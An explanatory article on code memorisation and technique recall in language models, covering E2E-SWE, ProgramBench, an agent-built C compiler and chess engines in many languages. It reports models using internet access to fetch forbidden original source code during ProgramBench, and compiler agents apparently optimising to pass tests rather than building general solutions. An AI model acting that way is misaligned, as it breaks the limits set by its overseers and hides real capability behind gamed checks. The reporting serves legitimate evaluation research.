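For the smaller model, at least one of the 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55 percent of the factual questions, compared with 30 percent for the larger model. For the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer among those documents only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. The influential documents often explained the method instead. A document that calculated a slope in code or formulas ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and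 all 20 of the larger model's. One such document was a JavaScript function containing the expression (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1). Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others. Posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, appeared near the top about ten times as often as expected by chance.

This looks like technique recall, with the models applying a method from their sources to new numbers. It counts against the idea that a model must have seen each particular case, though it does not show that a model can improve on a published method. The five million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the sample could have left out more influential documents that contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained the answers to many intermediate steps and those documents did not rank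 highly. The tasks were also much simpler than writing a program.

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, estimated how fine-tuning examples influence a model's performance. Python examples helped most with Python tasks, but mathematics problems also helped, especially hard ones. Among programming tasks, easy ones were more useful. When the researchers changed the mix of examples accordingly, a model's score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench rose from 33.8 to 35.3 percent. The gain is about six problems in 400, too few to confirm the estimates.

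In *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured influence more directly. They trained a model with about a billion weights for one step on a piece of code and checked whether its error on benchmark solutions fell. The most useful code differed between tasks, for example between Python and the database language SQL. It also differed considerably from the code that language models rated as good training material. Code that looks good therefore does not always teach a model the most, which makes it harder to predict the quality of a model's output from the apparent quality of its sources.

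Influence estimates can also be wrong. The formula assumes that training has settled where the error is lowest, which is rarely true of large models, and researchers can only approximate *H*. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked the estimates by training small language models with and without sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. High-scoring documents were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact.

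The estimates become less reliable when many documents teach the same thing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented functions that each returned a fixed value, so they knew which documents had taught each answer. With one document per function, EK-FAC, the approximation that both Ruis and Kou used, ranked the right document first about 70 percent of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per function, it recovered only 45 percent of them. The figure for another method, TRAK, fell from about 90 percent to under 10.

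Part of the problem is that the usual measure of error gives little weight to tokens the model already predicts well. If the model gives a token a probability of *p*, the usual gradient contains a factor of 1 − *p*. At 99 percent confidence, this factor cuts the token's contribution to a hundredth, even if the token states the fact in question. The method then averages the token's score with those of the document's irrelevant tokens. Removing the factor and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

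Functionally memorised code is likely to be especially hard to trace in this way. The Python functions that OLMo reproduced in different text had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning, so removing any one version would barely change the model, and even a perfect estimate would give each a low score.

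## Whole repositories rebuilt from a specification

A function of 10 to 50 lines is short enough for a model to memorize. A complete program has thousands of lines, so a model writing one from memory has many more chances to make a mistake. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gave models tasks of this size and measured how much of their code matched the public original.

### How E2E-SWE works

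The Meta researchers chose 186 public GitHub repositories in 11 programming languages, just over half of them in Python. The repositories include parsers, database tools and web libraries, with a median length of 7,360 lines of code. For each one, a software engineer working with a language model wrote new tests of what the software does for its users, then a specification covering the behaviour the tests check.

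The model being tested gets the specification and an empty folder, with no network access. It chooses how to divide the program into files and which algorithms to use, and it writes a script that installs the result. The researchers run that script in a fresh container and then run the hidden tests. The median task has 38 hidden tests, and the model must pass all of a task's tests to pass the task.

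The new tests check only behaviour, so they avoid the requirements for specific names that affected SWE-bench Verified. To look for remaining faults, Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review the failures in 744 attempts by four models. According to this review, faulty tasks changed the result of only 16 attempts, or 2.2 percent. Opus 5 was also one of the four models, so an independent check would be more convincing.

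### Counting shared sequences

The measure of copying is 12-gram containment, the share of 12-token sequences in the model's code that also occur in the original:

containment = |*G*₁₂ ∩ *R*₁₂| ÷ |*G*₁₂|

*G*₁₂ contains every 12-token sequence in the generated code, including overlapping and repeated ones, and *R*₁₂ contains the same for the original repository. The numerator is the number of sequences they share.

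Suppose the original contains the bit-counting loop that erases the lowest 1 in each round:

`while (n) { n = n & (n - 1); count++; }`

If `++` counts as one token, the line has 19 tokens and eight overlapping sequences of 12. A model that writes the line unchanged scores 100 percent. If it renames `count` to `total`, four of the eight sequences contain the new name and no longer match, so the score drops to 50 percent. If it also renames `n`, no sequence matches and the score is zero, although the loop works as before.

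A high score therefore means long stretches of identical text, but a model with a low score may still have taken its logic from the original. The score also doesn't measure how much of the original a model reproduced. A model that copied 500 lines from a 10,000-line repository and wrote nothing else would score 100 percent.

The table shows nine of the 13 models. The success rates are pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt, averaged over four runs. The overlap figures come from one run per model.

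| Model | Tasks solved | Highest containment on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 98% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98% | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98% | 24 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.8% | 23% | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45.2% | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 92% | 2 | 1 |
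| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 95% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33% | 0 | 0 |

The other four models had no task above 50 percent either.

The highest scores almost certainly come from verbatim recall. A specification fixes some names and formats, so any two solutions will share some text. But all 13 models worked from the same specifications, and eight of them never produced a solution that shared more than about a third of its sequences with an original. The specifications alone can't explain an overlap of 98 percent, and the agents couldn't have downloaded the code because they had no network access.

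The low scores of the GPT models don't prove that they memorised less, since their weights may hold passages that they did not output.

### Copied programs often failed too

Ding and colleagues compared each model's success rate on tasks above 50 percent containment with its rate on the rest. On the high-containment tasks, Fable 5 did 0.6 percentage points worse, Opus 5 did 9.6 points better, and Opus 4.8 did 5.3 points better. This is surprising because each task's reference solution is the original repository, so a perfect copy should pass.

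The groups are too small to establish whether copying helped. Opus 5 had 25 high-overlap tasks, so its 9.6-point advantage amounts to two or three extra successes. By a rough calculation, each difference has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the true difference for Opus 5 could be anywhere from a 10-point disadvantage to an advantage of nearly 30 points. A model might also copy more or less of a given repository in a second run, which would move tasks from one group to the other.

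The two groups may also differ in difficulty. The copied repositories are probably better known, and they could be larger and harder to rebuild. If so, copying might help a good deal but only raise the success rate on hard tasks to the rate on easy ones. GPT-5.6 Sol copied little, so its success rate on the same 25 tasks would indicate how hard they are, but the paper does not report it.

Imperfect recall probably explains some of the failures. At about ten tokens a line, a 5,000-line program contains about 50,000 sequences. A score of 98 percent leaves 1,000 of them unmatched. One changed token breaks up to 12 sequences, so about 80 separate changes could account for these. Most of the changes might be harmless, but one wrong comparison can make the program fail the task. A model may also reproduce an older version of the project, or copy the parts it memorized and leave out a feature it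 didn't.

Finally, the low-overlap group isn't free of memorisation, because a count of shared text barely detects functional memorisation. If memorisation helped on both groups of tasks, the difference between them would understate its effect.

### Strong results without copying

A model can rebuild most of these programs without reproducing their text. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61.2 percent of the tasks, and its containment never exceeded 14 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra and Opus 4.8 had almost identical success rates, although Opus 4.8 had 24 high-overlap tasks and Terra had none.

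Copied text also can't account for most of the Claude models' success. Leaving out the high-overlap tasks would change Opus 5's score by little more than one point. If all of those tasks were counted as failures, it would still have solved between 57 and 58 percent of the benchmark. That would put it behind Sol, so the ranking of the leading models could depend on copying, even though their general level does not. Opus 4.8 scored 29 points higher than Opus 4.6, and by the same calculation its high-overlap tasks contributed only about seven of those points.

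Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also solved more tasks with each increase in reasoning effort, except that Opus 4.8 did not improve further at the highest setting. Models that work out a design should benefit from more reasoning, but longer reasoning might also help a model remember a design.

The same 13 models ranked very differently on NL2Repo-Bench, an older set of 104 Python repositories that uses each project's own tests. Opus 5 solved 23 tasks and Fable 5 solved 20, while Sol solved only eight. The top five models were the only five with any high-overlap tasks on E2E-SWE, although the fourth and fifth beat the sixth by only one task. A project's own tests may depend on internal functions that a correct rebuild doesn't need, so remembering the original would help. Ding and colleagues suggest that unfair tests may be holding scores down, but they did not measure containment on this benchmark. The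 pattern still resembles the advantage that memory gave models on SWE-bench Verified's narrow tests.

### ProgramBench: rebuilding a program from its behaviour

A specification already contains much of the analysis that a model would otherwise have to do. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the model a working program, which it can run but not read, and the user documentation. The model has to discover the program's behaviour by trying inputs and then write new source code, in any language, that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. Hidden tests, a median of 770 per program, compare the new program's output with the original's.

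In May 2026, none of the nine models tested passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 percent of the tests for 3 percent of the programs. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a forum post from that month, argued that the hidden tests made a perfect result impossible. Yang and colleagues say every test is fair because a model can run the same command on the original program and see the expected output.

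Later results support them on at least some of the tasks. Lieret (2026) announced on 12 May that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task at two effort settings, in C at one and in Python at the other, so at least one solution was in a different language from the original. By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 had passed every test for 37 of the programs (18.5 percent) and at least 95 percent of the tests for 70.5 percent of them, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 478*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic.

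All the programs come from public repositories, so models have probably trained on many of them. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces 50 similar tasks with stricter checks, argues that this may not help much, because a model that has read some code can't necessarily reconstruct it from observed behaviour. Vetto compares this with the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B often fails to infer that B is A. The comparison fits only partly, because documentation usually makes a famous program easy to recognise, and a model that recognises it can try to write out the source from the beginning. ProgramBench instructs models to work from observation even if they recognise the program.

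The first results nevertheless suggest that size and complexity mattered more than familiarity. FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter are among the best-known open-source programs, but all nine models did poorly on them and much better on smaller tools such as the file manager nnn. This counts against a simple version of the coverage form of the ceiling claim, in which many public copies of a program are enough for good code.

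When Yang and colleagues repeated the test with internet access, models often looked up the answer. Nine judge models reviewed the records of four models' work. For three of the four, a majority of judges flagged between 20 and 36 percent of the tasks for cheating, usually because the model had found the original source code, which the instructions forbade. Some cases were hard to classify. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of libraries that one program used, but not of the program itself, and five of the nine judges called this cheating. The main test runs offline because a model with internet access may look up code instead of recalling it or working it out.

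### Forcing a different language

A model that relies on the original program's text should do worse if it can't use that program's language. Yang and colleagues tested this by requiring every solution to be in a different language from the reference program. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, rose by 4.2 percent for each of the three GPT models, and barely changed for the other four.

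The gains are evidence that the GPT models' ordinary scores did not depend on reciting source code. The size of the gains is harder to interpret, because the rule also changed how easy the programming was. Under the rule, the share of solutions written in Python rose from 36 to 51 percent across all models. Python usually takes fewer lines than C or Rust, and models have been trained on a great deal of it. The researchers suggest that models may be poor at choosing the language that suits them best, so the rule could push some of them towards a better choice.

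The rule also changed less than it seems to, because models had already chosen a different language from the original in half of the ordinary runs. An average over all tasks therefore dilutes any effect on the runs where the rule did change the language.

Lost recall is only one possible explanation for the two Claude models' results. Opus 4.6 had no task above 33 percent containment on E2E-SWE, so verbatim copying seems unlikely to explain its drop here, although the programs were different. The model may write better Rust or Go than Python.

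One could separate the two effects by having models rebuild Go programs and Rust programs in both languages. If Rust is simply harder to write, scores will be lower in Rust for both sets of programs. Any further advantage for a program's original language would suggest that the models are recalling its text.

Even that experiment would detect only memory tied to the wording. A model can write a design it remembers, such as the textbook structure of Claude's C compiler, in any language, so changing the language does not rule out technique recall or functional memorisation.

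### How the models' programs differ from the originals

Code structure is another sign of whether a model recited a repository, because a recited copy would keep much of the original layout. Yang and colleagues compared 207 solutions that passed at least 75 percent of their tests with the human-written programs. The median solution had 1,173 lines in three files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a median of 44 functions, compared with 182 in the originals, and its functions averaged 35 lines, compared with 24.

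This is good evidence that the models did not reproduce whole repositories from memory, though they could still have copied individual functions. It is weaker evidence that their code is more concise. Some solutions failed up to a quarter of the tests, so they may be shorter partly because they lack features. The newer models' solutions on E2E-SWE were also much shorter than the original repositories, but those specifications deliberately leave out some of what the originals do.

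Whether the models' programs are better or worse than the originals depends on the kind of quality. Both benchmarks define correctness as matching the original's behaviour, so a model can equal the original but never score higher. This makes the benchmarks useful for distinguishing recall from derivation, but unsuitable for testing the best-source form of the ceiling claim. ProgramBench doesn't measure speed or memory use, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a solution could pass while running many times slower than the original.

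The human programs are probably easier to maintain. The models' few large files with long functions leave a colleague less to read, but make it harder to find and change one part safely. The models can't have copied this structure from the programs they were rebuilding, which are split into smaller parts. One possible cause is that some models write a program in one go. GPT-5.4 usually produced nearly all its code in a single step and modified existing files only 1.2 times per task on average. But Sonnet 4.6 modified existing files 18.3 times per task and still wrote longer functions than the originals. Another possible cause is reinforcement learning that rewards passing tests, since a program in one long file can pass as many tests as a well-organised one.

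## Known techniques in new programs: a C compiler in Rust and a chess engine in TeX

A program can follow a textbook design even when nobody has written its code before. This is technique recall on the scale of a whole program, and two projects from 2026 are examples. In one, copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote a C compiler in Rust. In the other, coding agents wrote chess engines in 17 languages, including TeX, a typesetting language. Books, wikis and open-source projects describe in great detail how to build compilers and chess engines, so it is fairly easy to see what the models took from these sources.

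### Sixteen agents and a compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write one for Anthropic. Each agent worked in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. It claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, did the work, and merged its changes with the other agents'. No agent was in charge, and none had internet access.

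After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the agents had produced about 100,000 lines of Rust that use only Rust's standard library. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families. It also compiles SQLite, FFmpeg and the game Doom, and it passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites.

Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests. Small failing tests were easy to divide among the 16 agents, but compiling the kernel was a single huge task, so the agents all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. He solved this with GCC, an established open-source compiler. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled, and further rounds narrowed down which ones. GCC therefore gave the agents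 correct behaviour to compare against as they worked.

The compiler fails on some projects. The part of Linux that starts an ordinary PC needs 16-bit code of at most 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's version took more than 60, so GCC compiles that part instead. The compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still unreliable. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini judges the quality of the Rust code reasonable but nowhere near that of an expert's.

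The compiler's weakest point is the speed of the programs it produces. Even with every optimisation switched on, they are less efficient than those GCC produces with every optimisation switched off. Carlini gives no timings, but this is a poor result, especially since he had assigned one agent specifically to making the output efficient. Claude had almost certainly trained on GCC's public source code, but that was not enough for it to write a compiler that matched GCC.

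### What the compiler's middle stage borrowed

Most compilers first turn source code into an intermediate form, which they simplify before producing machine instructions. Take three lines of C:

`int x = 5;`
`if (c) x = 7;`
`return x;`

A simple translation gives `x` a place in memory, writes 5 there, perhaps overwrites it with 7, and reads it back. Memory is slow, and later stages can't easily tell which value the read will return. A standard step called Mem2Reg replaces the place in memory with separate names that each receive a value only once:

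`x1 = 5`
`if c: x2 = 7`
`x3 = φ(x1, x2)`
`return x3`

The symbol φ selects `x2` if the program took the branch and `x1` if it did not. This arrangement, called static single assignment (SSA), goes back to research at IBM in the 1980s, and most optimising compilers use it. It makes other optimisations simple. For example, if a program computes `a1 * b1` twice, neither value can have changed in between, so the compiler can reuse the first result, which is called common subexpression elimination.

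Lattner found Mem2Reg and other features of his own project, LLVM, in the new compiler's intermediate form. One is an instruction called GetElementPtr, which calculates where an item is stored. If each record in an array takes 8 bytes and its second field starts at byte 4, the second field of record 3 (counting from zero) is 3 × 8 + 4 = 28 bytes from the start of the array. Every C compiler has to do this calculation, but nothing in the C language suggests the name GetElementPtr, so the name is good evidence that this part of the design came from LLVM. The use of SSA is much weaker evidence because Carlini had asked for it, although he left the details to the agents.

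Lattner also wrote that Claude "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust. Shared names and a shared design aren't enough to show this. Derek Jones, in *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), at first suspected that the code consisted of pieces of existing compilers, but found no matches when he searched for a selection of its comments. Waldek Hebisch (2026) replied on the newsgroup comp.compilers that one can mechanically rename variables and rearrange control structures, so a failed search proves little. He thought the part of the first version that splits source code into tokens looked like something from a textbook.

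Hebisch's objection is even stronger when the language changes. GCC and LLVM are written mainly in C and C++, so even a faithful translation into Rust would share few 12-token sequences with them. Determining whether a model translated existing code or recalled known techniques would require comparing individual routines, ideally with the help of a reference model, but no reference model of similar ability is available.

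### Errors the compiler lets through

Jones, who has written commercial compilers and a book analyzing the C standard sentence by sentence, tried the new compiler on unusual examples from the book. It handled complex numbers, awkward rules about where names are visible, and oddities of the preprocessor. But it accepted many programs that it should have rejected, including ones that added two structs (records with several fields) or declared two variables with the same name in the same scope. A programmer who makes one of these mistakes gets a faulty program instead of an error message. Carlini's list of limitations does not include this problem.

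Jones blames the training data. He argues that public source code mostly compiles, so it contains few of the errors that a compiler has to detect, and a model trained on it will not learn to look for them. If he is right, this is a clear case of training data limiting a model's code by what it omits.

One weakness of this argument is that examples of broken C are only one way to learn the rules a compiler writer needs to know. The C standard lists them in words. Clang, the C compiler built on LLVM, has extensive public code for checking them, and its test suite contains many invalid programs labelled with the expected error. Programmers also go to forums every day with code that fails to compile. Claude had probably trained on a good deal of this, and a model that can write a compiler can very likely explain why adding two structs is an error.

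The tests are a better explanation. Carlini's agents worked towards compiling real projects and passing test suites of mostly valid programs. A compiler that never rejects any program can do well on both. Lattner independently concluded from other flaws that the agents had aimed to pass tests instead of building general solutions. Jones suggests giving the project a free collection of tests for the 80 sections of the standard that set such rules. If the same model could then write the missing checks, the gap would have come from the goal it was given and not from its training data. Neither Jones nor Carlini reports trying this.

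Jones noticed another fault that his theory does not explain. The compiler contains code for common subexpression elimination, but when he examined the machine instructions for a few test programs, the repeated calculations were still there. The agents had recalled a standard technique that apparently did nothing in their compiler. Tests that check only a program's output can't detect this, because the output is the same with or without the optimisation.

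He also noticed that the middle stages have detailed comments while the first and last have few, and that books and papers cover the middle stages best. He guessed that people had written long prompts based on that literature, and that the 32 README files were edited prompts. But Carlini says he gave the agents little detail about the design and told them to keep extensive READMEs because each new session began with no memory of the last. The uneven comments may instead reflect how much of Claude's training data covered each stage.

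### The "clean-room" label

Carlini calls the compiler a clean-room implementation and adds that Claude had no internet access while writing it. The term usually means that the people writing the new program have not read the old one's source code. A model trained on GCC and LLVM doesn't meet that condition. Cutting off the internet stops an agent from looking up code, as agents in ProgramBench did when they had a connection, but the agent can still recall code from its training data.

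Lattner reports that some observers found standard headers and utility code in the project that strongly resembled existing versions. The headers are weak evidence of copying. The C standard fixes most of the names in them and many of the values, so independent versions look alike. Utility code can be written in more ways, so a close match there would be stronger evidence, especially if it included the same mistakes. Lattner doesn't name the observers or show the passages. He adds that the distinction between learning and copying becomes unclear when a system can reproduce specific code.

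### Three standard methods in chess

The agents that wrote the compiler had public compilers to draw on, including some in Rust, but several of the chess engines had no comparable precedents. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) report searching the web, GitHub and programmers' forums for earlier open-source chess engines of similar scope in TeX and in the specialised languages APL, Icon and Lean, and finding none.

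Between February and April 2026, Acher had two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write 34 chess engines. His opening request usually named the language and asked for an engine with a measured rating, without saying how to build one. He then installed missing tools, passed on error messages and asked for a stronger engine. He and Jézéquel later checked 374 follow-up prompts and found none that broke the rule against naming a method. The methods therefore came from the agents, but not necessarily from memory, because the agents had internet access.

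The most important method is alpha-beta search. A chess engine looks ahead by trying its own moves, the opponent's replies, and so on, then scoring the final positions. Suppose the first move it tries leads, after the opponent's best reply, to a score of +1, meaning one pawn ahead. The engine then tries another move and finds a reply that leaves it at −3. That move can therefore score no better than −3, so the engine rejects it without checking the other replies. If every position has 30 legal moves, a full search of four half-moves (two turns for each player) scores 810,000 final positions. Alpha-beta reduces that to 1,799 if the engine always tries the best move first.

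The engine uses piece-square tables to help score a position. It gives each piece a basic value and adjusts that value for the square the piece stands on. A knight might be worth 300 points, plus 20 in the centre, where it controls many squares, or minus 40 in a corner. The engine will therefore tend to move its knights towards the centre without any explicit plan to do so.

Quiescence search deals with a flaw in stopping at a fixed depth. If the search ends just after a queen takes a pawn, the engine appears to be a pawn ahead, even if the opponent can take the queen next. The engine therefore searches past the depth limit, but usually considers only captures. The player to move may also decline every capture and accept the current score, which is called standing pat. An optional refinement, delta pruning, stops searching a position when even winning a queen would not raise the score to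 what the engine can already get elsewhere.

The Chess Programming Wiki documents all three methods, and anyone can read them in open-source engines such as Stockfish, Sunfish and GNU Chess. The agents' code shows clear signs of this shared knowledge. Acher and Jézéquel extracted 26 quiescence routines and found the same five steps in every one. The term "stand pat" appeared, in various spellings, in 19 of them across 11 languages. Eleven routines used delta pruning, always with a margin of 900 to 950 hundredths of a pawn. Acher and Jézéquel consider this number the clearest sign of a common source because the wiki gives it too. But chess books have long valued a queen at about nine pawns, so a programmer who worked out a margin independently would also arrive near 900. The term "stand pat" is better evidence because it comes from poker and nothing about chess requires it.

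### Whether the engines were copies

Acher and Jézéquel checked 29 of the engines for imported chess libraries, distinctive constants from well-known engines, and remarks in the agents' records about adapting someone else's program. Twenty-seven passed. One Rust engine used a public library for the board and the legal moves. In another engine, supposedly written in CSS, a language for styling web pages, a Python library handled the chess and the CSS only drew the board.

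The checks are good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against translation. The list of distinctive constants is short, and an agent could translate a public engine while choosing new numbers. Acher and Jézéquel also measured how much vocabulary pairs of quiescence routines shared, and it was typically 15 to 30 percent between languages. Most of those pairs consist of two agent-written engines, so a low figure is weak evidence about whether either came from a public one. The highest figure, 47 percent, was for a Java engine and a Rust version that an agent had translated from it on request. Even this known translation shared less than half its vocabulary with the original, so low overlap can't rule out translation in other cases.

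The variety of the designs is more convincing. One of two engines in C represents the board as rows of bits, and the other uses an eight-by-eight grid. None of the ten scoring routines that the researchers could extract uses the piece values from Sunfish or from the wiki's simple example. An engine in Lean computes the value of a square from its geometry instead of looking it up in a table. The agents seem to have started from a common description of how chess engines work and made many of the remaining choices themselves.

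### Fitting the search into TeX

TeX works by replacing commands with their definitions until only the contents of a page remain. It has no built-in arrays, so the agent had to build the board and the lists of moves out of macros (user-defined commands). It also has no return statement, which in most languages lets a search routine stop and return its score in a single line as soon as the score is high enough. TeX can check whether the score is high enough, but changes made inside a group of commands normally vanish when the group ends. The engine's quiescence routine therefore stores its answer with a global assignment, which survives the end of the group, so the calling routine can read it.

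The agent had to change the same method in different ways for other languages. Rocq, a language for mathematical proofs, accepts a recursive function only if it is certain to finish, so the agent added a counter that decreases with every call. In COBOL, a business language from 1959, the agent computed the limits for each deeper search in named storage fields.

Global assignments and decreasing counters are familiar techniques among TeX and Rocq users. The agents had to work out how to combine them with a chess search, apparently without a published example. This is a modest kind of derivation, which experienced programmers also do when they move a known method into an awkward language.

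The stronger TeX engine plays legal chess but looks only two half-moves ahead and needs more than 30 seconds a move. It kept running out of time in the researchers' matches, so it has no independent rating. The agent estimated its Elo rating at about 1,300, on a scale where a player rated 400 points above another should score about ten points out of eleven. This may well be too high, because most agents in the study overrated their engines by 200 to 1,100 points. A second engine, written in LaTeX, had a self-reported rating of about 550 and lost every test game.

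### How strength varied by language

Acher and Jézéquel had the engines play the same five opponents with the same time allowance, and used games between the engines to rate the weaker ones. The table covers ten of the languages and leaves out translated engines. The margins of error range from about 55 points to almost 300.

| Language | Independent ratings |
|---|---|
| Java | 1,509 and 2,096 |
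| Rust | 1,723, 1,841 and 1,989 |
| C++ | 1,680 and 1,709 |
| Ruby | 1,346 and 1,753 |
| Python | 1,499 and 1,616 |
| C | 1,402 and 1,440 |
| COBOL | 1,274 and 1,365 |
| Lean | 1,271 |
| APL | 686 |
| SQL | 523 |

The best two engines play like good club players and rank above Rustic, a respectable human-written engine rated 1,820. The leading engines, including Stockfish, whose source is public, are rated above 3,500. The agents' engines, like the compiler, therefore fall far short of the best public code. Acher did not try to reach that level and usually stopped when progress slowed, so the ratings are not an upper limit on what the models could do.

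Java and Rust are at the top of the table, and APL and SQL are at the bottom. This order could reflect how much public code each language has, which would support the coverage form of the ceiling claim, but languages with little public code are often also slow or badly suited to chess. Codex translated the best Java engine into Rust and COBOL, keeping the same design. The Rust version reached 1,922 and the COBOL version 1,404. The gap of about 520 points may come from slower execution, from the agent writing worse COBOL, or from both.

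C does not fit the coverage form well. A huge amount of C code is public, including several classic chess engines, and the fastest C engine examined about 4.2 million positions a second, compared with about 20,000 for Ruby. Yet the better Ruby engine is rated some 300 points above the better C engine, a gap that neither the amount of training data nor speed can explain.

The one chess engine written in Mojo gives the coverage form some support. It stalled at a rating of about 900 in the agent's own matches. Mojo is a young language with far less public code than C or Java. Lattner's company Modular designed it to run fast, so slow execution is not an obvious explanation for the low rating. However, the engine came from a single short session of seven prompts, so the evidence is weak.

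### Unfamiliar languages as a test of coverage

Benchmarks that check only for the right answer can separate the two explanations better than chess can, because they don't penalise slow programs. *Do Programming Languages Still Matter?* (2026), a blog article about the chess study, also summarises a June 2026 paper by Sharma, Thorat and Chopra on coding agents in unfamiliar languages. In that paper, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting scored 99.7 percent, and the mini version scored 32.5 percent.

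Neither model can have seen much code in such languages, so the 67-point gap between them is probably due more to general ability than to coverage. The near-perfect score also contradicts the coverage form as stated.

However, the agents had worked around the problem by writing a program in a familiar language that generated the code in the unfamiliar one. When they had to write the unfamiliar language directly, scores fell by 46 to 63 percentage points. The agents still depended on training data coverage, but it could be coverage of a different language from the one the task required.

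The chess study includes an example of the same approach in Brainfuck, a language with only eight instructions, which mostly move along a strip of memory and change the number found there. Brainfuck has no variables or functions, and a program can't look up a square by its number. Claude Code wrote about 7,400 lines of Python that generate a 5.6-megabyte chess engine in Brainfuck. Reading a square takes about 20 kilobytes of generated code because the code has to distinguish all 64 possibilities. When Acher asked whether the chess logic could stay in Python, the agent argued for keeping it in Brainfuck.

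A large drop in directly written code reflects more than missing training data, because Brainfuck is exhausting to write by hand however many examples one has read. A sensible human programmer would use a generator too. A fairer test would use a new language as convenient as Python, so that only the lack of examples made it hard. The swapped-operator experiments by Thimmaiah and colleagues came close, but their models had to predict what programs would do rather than write them.

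Even when agents can write a program in an unusual language, it can cost more. Acher and Jézéquel priced every session at the same rate per token. A typical chess engine in a mainstream language took seven prompts and about $40, while engines in COBOL and Brainfuck took roughly 25 to 50 prompts and $60 to $480, with much of the agents' effort spent on debugging.

### What technique recall can supply

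The two projects suggest that a current model can implement the standard design of a well-documented kind of program in almost any language, including one in which nobody has published such a program. That is enough to refute the coverage form as a claim about whether code will work. Knowing the standard design also gives the model a much better starting point than the average form predicts, since most public code is far less ambitious than an optimising compiler.

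The chess agents reliably wrote the core of each method but often left out the same secondary features, such as searching every escape from check, not only captures. Some of the rarer refinements appeared mainly after Acher asked for a stronger engine, so the agents knew of them but did not use them by default.

A model can know a technique without knowing whether its own version works. The chess agents tested their engines without being asked, but they typically played only 10 to 30 games against each opponent, with very little time per move, so their ratings could easily be wrong by 300 points. One agent believed that its C engine was rated 1,997, but the independent rating was a little over 1,400. Acher and Jézéquel restarted the same model from that engine with a budget of 30 prompts and had it measure progress against properly rated opponents. The engine improved from 1,415 to 1,798,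 at a cost of about $30.

This was a single run, and the extra work would probably have improved the engine somewhat even with the old measurements. But the model and its training data had not changed, so a gain of almost 400 points means that the same data could support a stronger engine than the first. The compiler's idle optimisation may be a similar case. Claude knew the technique well enough to write it down, and a test that counted the remaining calculations would have exposed the fault.

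## Flaws carried over from training code

The chess engine improved although the model and its training data stayed the same. *Quality In, Quality Out* instead changed the training data and kept the model and the tasks the same. This directly tests the average form of the ceiling claim, which predicts that a model trained on ordinary public code will repeat that code's common mistakes.

### Training with and without flawed functions

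The researchers took Python functions from The Stack, a public collection of source code, using only those that had written descriptions. They used 4.4 million for training and kept another 551,641 for testing. In the test, a model saw only a function's description and signature and had to write the rest.

To find flaws, they used Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for patterns known to cause problems, without running the code. Of its 686 rules, 582 concern security, and the rest catch other problems, such as files that a program opens but never closes. Semgrep flagged 4.98 percent of the training functions and found syntax errors in another 0.84 percent. More than half of the problems were failures to follow good practice, such as a web request with no time limit.

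The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 1.3 billion weights. They trained one copy on all the functions and the other on the 4.16 million that remained after the flawed ones were removed.

| | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on cleaned functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated functions with a quality issue | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
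| Generated functions with syntax errors | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval tasks solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Removing 6 percent of the training functions cut the rate of flawed output by 63 percent, with almost no change in correctness. One prompt was for a function that hashes a vehicle listing's ID, turning it into a short fixed-length code. The first copy used MD5, an old method that attackers can defeat, and the second used the stronger SHA-256.

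Security improved less than the overall figure suggests. Multiplying the paper's totals by its percentages gives about 5,000 security problems from the first copy and 2,800 from the second, a fall of 45 percent. Maintainability problems fell by 71 percent. Two types, method calls without their parentheses and `if` statements whose two branches do the same thing, were common in the first copy's output but rare in its training data. The steep fall after cleaning suggests that the model had amplified rare flaws, so how common a flaw is in the training data does not directly predict how common it is in the output.

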